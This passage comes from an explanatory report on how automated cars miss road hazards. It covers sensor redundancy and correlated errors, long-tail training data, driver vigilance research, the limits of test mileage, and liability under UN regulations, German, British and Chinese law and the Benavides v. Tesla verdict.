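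It is also unclear what share of the crashes began with a missed hazard. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA could estimate for 109 crashes how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. In 59 (54%), it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for more than ten. Failure to respond to a visible hazard was evidently common in these crashes, but the software may have detected some of the hazards and responded badly. The crashes also happened before the 2023 recall and involved an older system than Full Self-Driving.

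Carmakers could measure misses much more directly. They could take a random sample of the occasions when a driver braked hard or took over, and have people check the recordings for objects in the lane that were missing from the car's list of detected objects. This would count the misses where the driver stepped in. They would need a second sample, from ordinary driving, to find misses that nobody noticed and that caused no harm. To turn the counts into rates, carmakers would also have to publish miles driven with the automation on, by speed, road type and light. Independent reviewers would need access to some of the recordings, since the carmaker has an interest in the result.

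American regulators do not require carmakers to report the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require this in 2017, then closed the recommendation in 2026 and classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. The NTSB did not repeat the request in its six new recommendations.

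## Projections: how better perception changes the risk

Carmakers do not publish how often their cars miss hazards, so projections cannot extend a measured trend. They rely instead on arguments about how fast perception can improve and on experiments with people supervising machines that rarely fail.

### Two channels that seldom miss together

Better sensors and more training data give good reason to expect fewer misses. Lidar measures the distance to an object directly. Imaging radar, a newer type with finer resolution, also measures height, which helps to tell a bridge from a van underneath it. Training data are growing too. Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and its *Diagnosing the Long Tail* reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. The company has built software to search its data for rare failures and a simulator to recreate them.

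Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, calculates in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* how reliable a driverless car must be. He starts from 3.2 trillion miles driven and 6 million crashes with injuries in the United States each year, or one such crash per 533,000 miles. At an average of 10 mph, that is one about every 50,000 hours.

The injury rate and the average speed used here both look wrong, but the errors nearly cancel. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or one per 1.3 million miles, and 10 mph is slow for an average. At 25 mph, that rate is one injury every 52,000 hours.

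Shashua then imagines 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day:

| Mean time between crashes caused by the car | In hours | The fleet has a crash every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human figure | 500,000 | day |
| 100 times | 5 million | 10 days |
| 1,000 times | 50 million | 100 days |

He argues that no operator could stay in business with a crash a day, so the car has to be at least 1,000 times better than a human driver. That is a commercial standard, and a car ten times better than a human would already prevent most injuries.

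To reach 50 million hours, Mobileye builds one system that can drive on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. If each system fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000), according to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020).

An earlier version of the argument, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), uses three subsystems and a majority vote. Its target is one dangerous sensing error per billion hours, counting both missed dangers and ghosts. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability *p* per hour, the whole system errs with a probability of at most

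6*cp*²

where *c* is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. With *c* = 1, each subsystem needs to make each kind of error only about once in 77,000 hours. Developers could then test each one on roughly 100,000 hours of driving, when the whole system would need a billion.

### What a small correlation does

The projected risk depends heavily on *c*. According to the 2017 paper, *c* should be small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can err over metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects but can fail in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but in different ways: a camera may miss a real object, while lidar may register droplets as an object that isn't there.

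Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, work out what happens if this is not quite true. For two channels that each miss with probability *p*, the chance that both miss is about

*ρp* + *p*²

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same errors). When *p* is tiny, the first term dominates. A correlation of just 0.01 limits the benefit of the second channel to a factor of 100, however good the channels are. In the majority-vote scheme, it would raise *c* to nearly 800, and the bound would worsen from one error per billion hours to one per 1.3 million.

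The effect is easier to see with stopped vehicles. Suppose each channel misses one in 100, and the car meets one every 50,000 km, as in the earlier invented example:

| Correlation | If one channel misses, the other also misses | Both miss | Distance between joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% of the time | 1 in 10,000 vehicles | 500 million km |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 250 million km |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1 in 920 | 46 million km |
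| 0.6 | 60% | 1 in 170 | 8 million km |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Using a different design for one network barely affected the correlation. Training the two on separate images lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters. The researchers also simulated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digits from different sides. This lowered the correlation more, but the errors were still not independent. They warn that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. The correlation on real roads could well be much lower.

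Two sensing channels are unlikely to miss vehicles independently, because some vehicles are hard for every sensor to detect. Suppose 1% of stopped vehicles are unlit, dark, low and at an odd angle, and each channel misses half of these and 0.5% of the rest. Each channel then misses about one vehicle in 100. Even if the channels err independently within each group, both miss about one vehicle in 400, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent across all vehicles. Both channels can miss the same trailer for different reasons. The camera may fail because the trailer is dark, while the radar software discards the echo because the trailer has never moved.

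### The case for cameras alone

Tesla relies on cameras alone, so its software never has to resolve conflicts between camera and radar data. Cameras are also cheap, so a carmaker can fit them to every car and learn from the whole fleet.

Mobileye's camera channel is some evidence that this can work. In an unedited 40-minute video, one of its test cars drove through Jerusalem with twelve cameras and no radar or lidar. But 40 minutes is too short to tell whether a system fails every 50 hours or every 50,000.

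Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), an account of a talk by Shashua, gives Tesla a figure of 5 to 10 hours between failures. This is poor evidence of how often today's Teslas miss a stopped vehicle, because the figure comes from a competitor, is nearly two years old, and probably counts any failure that a driver had to correct.

The choice between the approaches depends largely on how correlated the camera channel's misses are with those of the radar and lidar channel. An independent radar and lidar channel would cut the misses in the example above 100-fold, which would be hard to match with better camera software. With the hard-to-see trailers included, the same channel cuts misses only fourfold, and a few years of camera improvements might achieve the same reduction. Low sun is a particular problem for cameras alone because it can blind all the forward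 cameras at once.

### Rare objects, of which there are many

More sensors and more data won't help much if the remaining misses involve objects the software has hardly ever encountered. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it looks ordinary to a person. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained on scenes with rain or construction zones. Each such case may be rare, but he expects so many of them that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

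A simple model shows why progress might stall. Suppose a car misses 100 fairly common types of object, each encountered once per million km, and 100,000 rare types, each encountered once per 10 billion km. At first it misses something about every 9,000 km, usually a common type. After the car first misses a type, engineers fix that failure for good. After 10 million km, they have dealt with nearly all the common types but only about 100 of the rare ones, and the car still misses something every 100,000 km. Another 10 million km would make almost no difference. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail of such surprises could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

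Teslas on Full Self-Driving covered about 15 billion km in a year in North America. In the model, driving that far would expose 78% of the rare hazard types and cut the remaining misses nearly fivefold. Rare hazards are therefore much less of a barrier to a company with millions of cars than to one with a few hundred test vehicles, provided that the company notices the misses and the fixes work.

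The fixes may not work. Koopman cites a report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The cars' failure to stop is at least partly a problem of behaviour rather than detection, but it shows that a failure can persist after people know about it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, offer a mathematical reason for slow gains. During training, each rare example pushes the network in the right direction, but common examples push it in random directions whenever several responses would be correct and the data show only one. In their model, the training needed to learn a case grows with the inverse square of its frequency, so a case ten times rarer needs 100 times as much training.

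They combine this with a heavy tail of cases and find that the error falls as *T* to the power −*α*, where *T* is the amount of data and *α* shrinks as the tail gets heavier. Cutting errors 100-fold takes 100 times as much data if *α* is 1, 100 million times if it is 0.25, and 10²⁰ times if it is 0.1, which is more than any fleet could collect.

The last figure is not a reliable forecast for missed hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the exponent of 0.1 from language models and aim their argument at systems that learn to drive by imitating people, an approach that competes with Mobileye's. Much of the randomness in their model comes from decisions with several right answers, such as whether to overtake a truck, and disappears when there is only one, as with whether a van is standing in the lane. Developers can also search for rare cases instead of waiting for them, as Mobileye itself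 does.

A car does not have to know what an object is to avoid it. Lidar can detect a ladder or a sofa in the lane without identifying it. The software must still distinguish solid objects from steam and plastic bags, so some rare cases will remain difficult, but there should be fewer of them in detecting obstacles than in understanding traffic.

### A driver with less to do

As the system misses fewer hazards, the driver gets less practice at catching its misses and has less reason to look for them. In a similar task, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial and reporting its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 25% in the second.

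Rarity makes detection worse even without fatigue. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The 57% miss rate for rare road hazards, which the NTSB cited in its Ford investigation, fits this pattern.

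*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) disputes the usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer, which suggests that many were response errors rather than failures to see the target. This is less reassuring for a driver at 120 km/h, who has little time to correct an error.

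Dependable automation can also make people worse at noticing its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do two tasks by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. People caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Because the study compared constant with varying reliability, it doesn't measure how much attention falls with each gain in reliability.

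The same study suggests that this decline is not inevitable. When people had nothing to do but monitor the gauges, they detected failures well in every condition. A driver who only watches the road may therefore remain a good safeguard, and better driver monitoring could preserve some of that protection. But drivers have phones to distract them, and the DEKRA participants spent more time watching the traffic and controls after the car had failed than before. Drivers of a car that hardly ever fails would rarely get that reminder to pay attention.

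### Misses multiplied by failed rescues

This projection uses the same equation as the fleet records: crashes equal misses multiplied by the share of misses that drivers fail to correct. The numbers here are invented because nobody has measured how that share changes on real roads as misses become rarer.

| Situation | Misses per million km | Share not rescued | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
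| Today's car, fairly attentive driver | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Better car, equally attentive driver | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Better car, less attentive driver | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Better car, driver may look away | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |

A tenfold improvement in perception cuts crashes by 60% in the third row, rather than by 90%. In the last row, letting the driver read cancels out the improvement, so crashes return to their original level.

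Driver inattention can raise the risk only so far, because at worst drivers catch none of the system's misses. If they now fail to catch 10% of misses, cutting misses more than tenfold must reduce crashes, whatever drivers do. If they now fail to catch only 1%, misses must fall more than 100-fold to guarantee fewer crashes. The larger the share of misses drivers catch now, the more perception has to improve before a carmaker can safely let them look away.

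Drivers can fail to rescue a larger share of misses even if their attention stays the same. Suppose that eight of the ten misses per million km happen in daylight, where drivers fail to rescue 5%, and two at night, where they fail to rescue 30%. That gives one crash per million km. If better software eliminates all the daylight misses and one of the night-time ones, misses fall tenfold but crashes fall only to 0.3, because the share that drivers fail to rescue rises from 10% to 30%. The driver is in effect another sensor channel, and the calculations about correlation apply to human eyes too, since dark, unlit objects are hard for both cameras and people to see.

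Driverless cars still need human help. Koopman notes that robotaxi companies rely on remote assistants for situations the car cannot resolve, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and he considers that problem far from solved. When a car misses a trailer, nothing triggers a request for help, so remote assistants would probably intervene in very few cases of missed hazards.

### Proving that an event is rare

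Even a large improvement is hard to demonstrate. If crashes happen at a rate of *p* per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* km without one is about *e* to the power −*np*. To reject a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need that chance to be at most 5%, which requires

*n* ≥ 3/*p*

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one event per 100 million km requires 300 million km of driving without an event. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to about 470 million km.

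Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. They concluded that developers cannot prove the cars' safety through test driving before selling them.

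Fleets are much larger than in 2016. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles (about 320 million km) would be just enough to reject a rate of one event per 100 million km if no such event had occurred. Tesla's cars have driven far more miles, but a driver supervised nearly all of them.

Those miles also come from many versions of the software. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update, which may come weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could every change in the surroundings. To drive 300 million km within a week, a company would need about 170,000 cars, each covering 250 km a day. Most of the old evidence presumably still applies after a small update, but someone has to justify that assumption each time, and a retrained detector may miss objects that the previous version detected.

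According to *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, Mobileye can validate each of its separate perception channels, and later updates to them, on tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. This works only if the channels are nearly independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the method saves data only if near-independence is assumed without being demonstrated.

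Researchers have estimated the cost of testing perception directly against the standard they think the public would expect, 10 to 100 times safer than human driving. People would have to label at least 1.5 trillion images by hand, at a cost of at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automated labelling would now reduce that cost, but the labelling software could miss the same hazards as the car's perception system.

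Later methods get more information from each kilometre. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a statistical curve to recorded driving by people and automated cars, including rare extremes, and uses it to simulate crashes at rates consistent with recorded ones. Such a model needs far fewer kilometres because it learns from ordinary driving and near misses. But it describes how vehicles move, and a car that has not detected a trailer moves normally until the collision, so its earlier motion does not reveal the missed hazard.

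Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, combines many sources of evidence in a Bayesian risk estimate, which starts from an initial judgement and is revised as data arrive. Kodiak's *PRA Quantifying Safety* explains that missing evidence raises the estimated risk, which gives engineers a reason to test situations they have neglected. This rule is sensible for hazards someone has thought of, but for an object nobody has listed, the estimate still depends on how much risk the engineers allow for unknown hazards.

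## Laws and standards: why unwarned failures are treated differently

The law can fairly require a person to respond to a hazard only if they have some cue to do so. That cue can be an alert or, if the person is watching the road, the hazard itself. Level 2 rules require the driver to keep watching, so the sight of a stopped van has to serve as the warning. Level 3 rules let the driver look away, which leaves the takeover request as the only dependable cue. If the car fails to detect the van and makes no request, lawmakers have to decide whether anyone inside had a duty to act and, if nobody did, who is responsible for the crash.

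An alert also leaves evidence. If the car logs a takeover request, a court can compare the time of the request with the time of the driver's response. Without a request, the parties argue about what the driver should have noticed and what the car should have detected, which are both much harder to prove.

### Level 2: strict duties for faults, weaker ones for obstacles

Under SAE International's definition of Level 2, the driver must detect whatever the car misses. Use of SAE's levels is voluntary, but regulators have built on them. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts international vehicle rules, covers "driver control assistance systems" and equates them with Level 2. The driver remains responsible for control while using these systems. In countries that apply the regulation, authorities check each model against it before approving it for sale.

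The regulation's duties differ in strength depending on what goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| A sensor is blocked or misaligned | Be capable of detecting the failure, end the affected assistance safely and inform the driver |
| The car passes a limit of the system | Aim to detect this and, if it does, stop assisting and notify the driver immediately |
| An obstacle lies ahead | If it detects a risk of collision, aim to avoid the crash or make it less severe |

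"Aim to" means that the system should generally fulfil a duty but may not always be able to. The strictest duty in the table therefore concerns a failed sensor, while the duty about obstacles applies only once the system has detected a risk. A car that keeps its speed as it approaches a van it has not detected does not breach that duty. This difference follows the engineering distinction between faults and the insufficiencies covered by ISO 21448.

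However, UNECE also requires the system, within its limits, to assess its surroundings and respond as needed for its intended function. An authority could presumably refuse to approve a system that often missed stopped vans within those limits. But the maker sets the limits, and can exclude stopped vans approached at high speed. The car must also have automatic emergency braking that meets separate UN rules.

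Another paragraph requires the system's "control actions" to remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time. This requirement suits sudden steering or braking but applies poorly to a missed hazard, because a car that continues towards a van takes no new action for the driver to control.

UN Regulation 171 may change on some of these points. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs on system limits and on detecting driver disengagement.

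### What a line in the manual does

If a maker knows that its system cannot recognise one of its own limits, UNECE requires the maker to document the limit and satisfy the approval authority that the inability does not affect safe operation. The most natural justification is that the driver is watching. The maker describes the limit in the manual, and after a crash it can argue that the driver knew, or should have known, that the car might not stop.

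That argument depends on drivers reading the manual, remembering it and acting on it within a second or two. Even according to the regulation, neither it nor the authorities can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material.

A more serious objection is that people cannot supervise in this way even when they know the limit. In the Gothenburg experiments, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, even though they had been instructed about such limits. UNECE anticipates part of this problem, warning that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. Its answer is driver monitoring, but it acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver has mentally disengaged.

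Still, most of the Gothenburg drivers avoided the obstacle. If the law freed Level 2 drivers from responsibility, they would have less reason to watch the road, and there would be no other safeguard when the car missed a hazard. The experiments therefore weaken the case for treating the manual as a complete defence for the maker more than they weaken the case for requiring drivers to watch.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a driver who admitted fault

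American authorities do not approve Level 2 systems before sale, so courts often have to decide after a crash how far the driver's duty to supervise the system protects the manufacturer from liability. A Miami jury did so in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, above the 45 mph the cruise control allowed there. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

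According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no warning of any obstacle and never braked. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) states that Autopilot failed to detect the Tahoe, but the order lists the detection among the facts not materially in dispute, so the crash is an imperfect example of a missed hazard. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the braking functions, so the software may have discarded the Tahoe or been unable to act on it.

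McGee got two visual alerts. About 66 seconds before impact, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot switched itself off with another visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. By then the car was travelling at 62 mph and was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. It would have needed about 55 metres to stop, even if the brakes had acted at once.

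Tesla's defence resembled the Level 2 division of labour between driver and system. Fortune (2025) reports that the company expects drivers to follow the warnings in the car and the manual, and to obey traffic law. McGee largely agreed, testifying that he knew it was his job to detect a stop sign and that, if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres). But he believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car.

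According to the manual, Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but Tesla let drivers switch it on along roads like this one. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida also noted that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

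Judge Beth Bloom let claims of defective design and inadequate warning against Tesla go to trial, but dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. According to Stempel (2025), she held that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Disclosing a limitation may therefore protect a manufacturer less if the disclosure is hard to find.

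The jury assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November 2026.

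### The arguments on appeal

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a geographic restriction to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads
- a camera to monitor the driver
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

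The groups argue that none of these features was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false braking. That is a fair objection to the third feature but not to the first two, which would not have required the car to detect anything ahead.

They also argue that Tesla had no duty to warn, because everyone knows that it is dangerous to run a stop sign while looking for a phone. But the dispute was over the more specific risk that Autopilot would not brake for a parked vehicle, which is not obvious from the driver's seat. McGee knew that he should watch the road, but he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle if he didn't.

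*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs told the appeals court the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. The evidence about McGee himself is mixed. He probably watched videos of drivers using the system hands-free, but he did not think claims by Tesla's chief executive had influenced his purchase. The Gothenburg results also complicate the warning claim, because they suggest that a clearer manual might not have changed what he did. The design claim does not have this weakness. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the remedy in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day and so prevented the crash.

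A Florida appeals court ruled more favourably for Tesla in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). It rejected a claim for punitive damages because Autopilot was state of the art, met industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the facts nearly identical to those in *Benavides*, but the car in *Banner* drove under a truck that was crossing the highway, which makes the case closer to a missed hazard. The ruling concerned only punitive damages, so it does not settle whether a maker must compensate the victims of a missed hazard.

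Even if the liability finding stands, the award may shrink. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The business groups apply the cap to Tesla's 33% share, $42.57 million, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Bloom applied it to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, so the $200 million punitive award was well within the cap.

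The business groups warn that such verdicts will discourage makers from offering safety technology. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are plausible, and a verdict about one 2019 crash is little evidence of which is larger.

### Level 3: the car must stop without being asked

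UN Regulation 157 covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, a type of Level 3 system. Drivers may use them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, according to a summary by Bazilinskyy and colleagues. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but an amendment adopted in 2022 raised it to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop. The regulation does not ban use at night, in rain or in roadworks. Each manufacturer states the conditions its system can handle, and the car must hand control back to the driver or stop safely when those conditions no longer hold.

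To hand control back to the driver, the car issues a transition demand, or takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally a gentle stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds.

That is too slow for a van that comes into view at 150 metres, so the regulation sets a separate duty for emergencies. It treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not avoid it, a threshold that UN Regulation 171 also uses. At 130 km/h, the car reaches this point about 130 metres from a stationary van. The car must then brake or swerve by itself, whether or not the driver is paying attention.

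UN Regulation 157 also requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed up to its maximum. Unlike the Level 2 rule, this duty applies even if the system has not detected the hazard. A Level 3 system that could not reliably detect stopped vans would therefore fall short of the requirement, and a warning about stopped vans in the manual would not make it compliant. But approval tests can cover only some vehicles and obstacles, so an approved car may still miss one that the tests did not include.

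The minimum-risk manoeuvre does not help with such a miss, because it normally follows an unanswered demand.

### The same missed van in Germany and Britain

German and British law differ on whether a driver reading in a Level 3 car on a motorway has any duty to act if the car fails to detect a van in its lane.

Section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since 2017, lets the driver turn away from the traffic but requires them to remain receptive. The driver must take over without delay if the system requests it, or if they recognise, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

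The van probably does not create a duty under the second rule. The system is meant to handle stopped vehicles on a dry motorway, so the van does not make it obvious that the car has left its permitted conditions, as a sudden snowstorm could. A court might still decide that a driver who looked up and saw the car failing to brake should have realised that it was not working as intended. The argument is weaker for a driver who never looked up, because the law allowed them to look away.

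Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer rule. The person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand and the time for responding runs out. The government planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

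The Act follows a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. They reasoned that someone who is allowed to do other things cannot be relied on to notice danger without a demand to take over. In their view, a system whose safety depends on someone monitoring the road is not self-driving and should not be authorised as such. Their position is stricter than that of SAE International, which expects a Level 3 user to notice an evident mechanical failure.

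The German rule preserves some chance that a driver will step in, but it invites judgement in hindsight, because a van three metres tall looks like an obvious circumstance after a crash. The British rule avoids this problem but gives a user who happens to see the van no criminal-law incentive to brake, although the user's own safety should be incentive enough.

The evidence on drivers mostly favours the British assumption. In DEKRA's test, nobody corrected the unannounced drift in time. Bazilinskyy and colleagues, however, conclude from their eight driving assessors that safe use of Level 3 requires active monitoring. If they are right, drivers can use such a car safely only by giving up the main benefit that the law allows.

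In both countries, compensation for victims depends much less on whether the driver had a duty. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault, and compulsory insurance covers this liability. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker.

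### China: two standards and a draft law

China is introducing separate mandatory standards for Level 2 and for Levels 3 and 4, and is revising its traffic law. The table gives the main requirements reported so far:

| | Detecting obstacles | Warning and takeover | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 standard, from January 2027 | Reported changes concern the driver | Steering wheel that senses skin, plus monitoring inside the cabin | Driver |
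| Level 3 and 4 standard, from 1 July 2027 | As safe as a qualified, attentive human driver | At Level 3, a check that the driver can take over, and a safe stop if the driver does not respond | Maker bears some responsibility |
| Draft traffic law, first reading August 2026 | Set by the standards | Handover not fully addressed | Maker or importer, for violations while the car drives itself |

The Level 2 standard mainly addresses drivers who rely too much on the car, which investigators identified as the problem in the Changan crash. Some drivers have hung a weight on the steering wheel to imitate the pull of a hand, City News Service reports, and a wheel that senses skin should prevent this. Such a wheel would not help a driver who holds it and waits for the car to brake. At Level 2, the driver is fully responsible for accidents, according to Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic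 Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026).

China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) describes an attentive human driver as the benchmark for Levels 3 and 4. This benchmark has an advantage over a list of test targets because it also covers objects that nobody listed. An attentive driver would notice an overturned truck on a clear road, so a car that misses one falls short of it. But regulators could also apply the benchmark to average safety. A car that avoids many ordinary human errors might then meet it even if it occasionally missed a truck that any attentive person would see.

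The draft law would put the maker's responsibility into national law. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would be legally responsible for traffic violations committed while an autonomous function is active. A company claiming that the function had nothing to do with the violation would have to provide evidence. This requirement suits missed hazards because the maker holds the data on what the car detected. Level 2 drivers would not benefit, since a car using driver assistance would count as a conventional vehicle.

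Yicai Global describes the same provision as covering accidents, which suggests much wider liability. Sixth Tone's narrower account is probably safer to rely on because it cites Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions. He cautions that the draft does not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

The distinction matters to anyone a car injures. If a Level 3 car hits a stopped van, the violation might be failing to keep a safe distance, and the state would penalise the maker. The family in the van would still have to establish who pays for their injuries. The draft would extend compulsory insurance to autonomous vehicles, which should cover part of the compensation, but any claim beyond the insurance would depend on other law.

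The draft also leaves open what happens if the system switches itself off just before impact, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo crash. If responsibility depended only on which mode was active at impact, the driver would be blamed even if the system had detected the van at the last moment and switched off, leaving no time to act. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting the system as active for some seconds after it switches off, as American crash-reporting rules do for 30 seconds. Zheng also wants clearer rules on how long makers must keep data and how to prevent tampering.

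### Few Level 3 cars to apply the rules to

The Level 3 rules apply to very few cars. In Europe, BMW and Mercedes-Benz are retreating from Level 3. China gave its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025, to two electric saloons. One, from Changan, was limited to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other, from BAIC's Arcfox, was limited to 80 km/h in Beijing. By contrast, 70.5% of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had Level 2 systems, according to China Daily.

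The UN has also been preparing a global regulation for automated driving systems that would cover more than the lane-keeping systems in UN Regulation 157. Its vehicle-rules forum planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. Even a strict regulation would leave Level 2 cars under the weaker duty to respond to obstacles they have detected.
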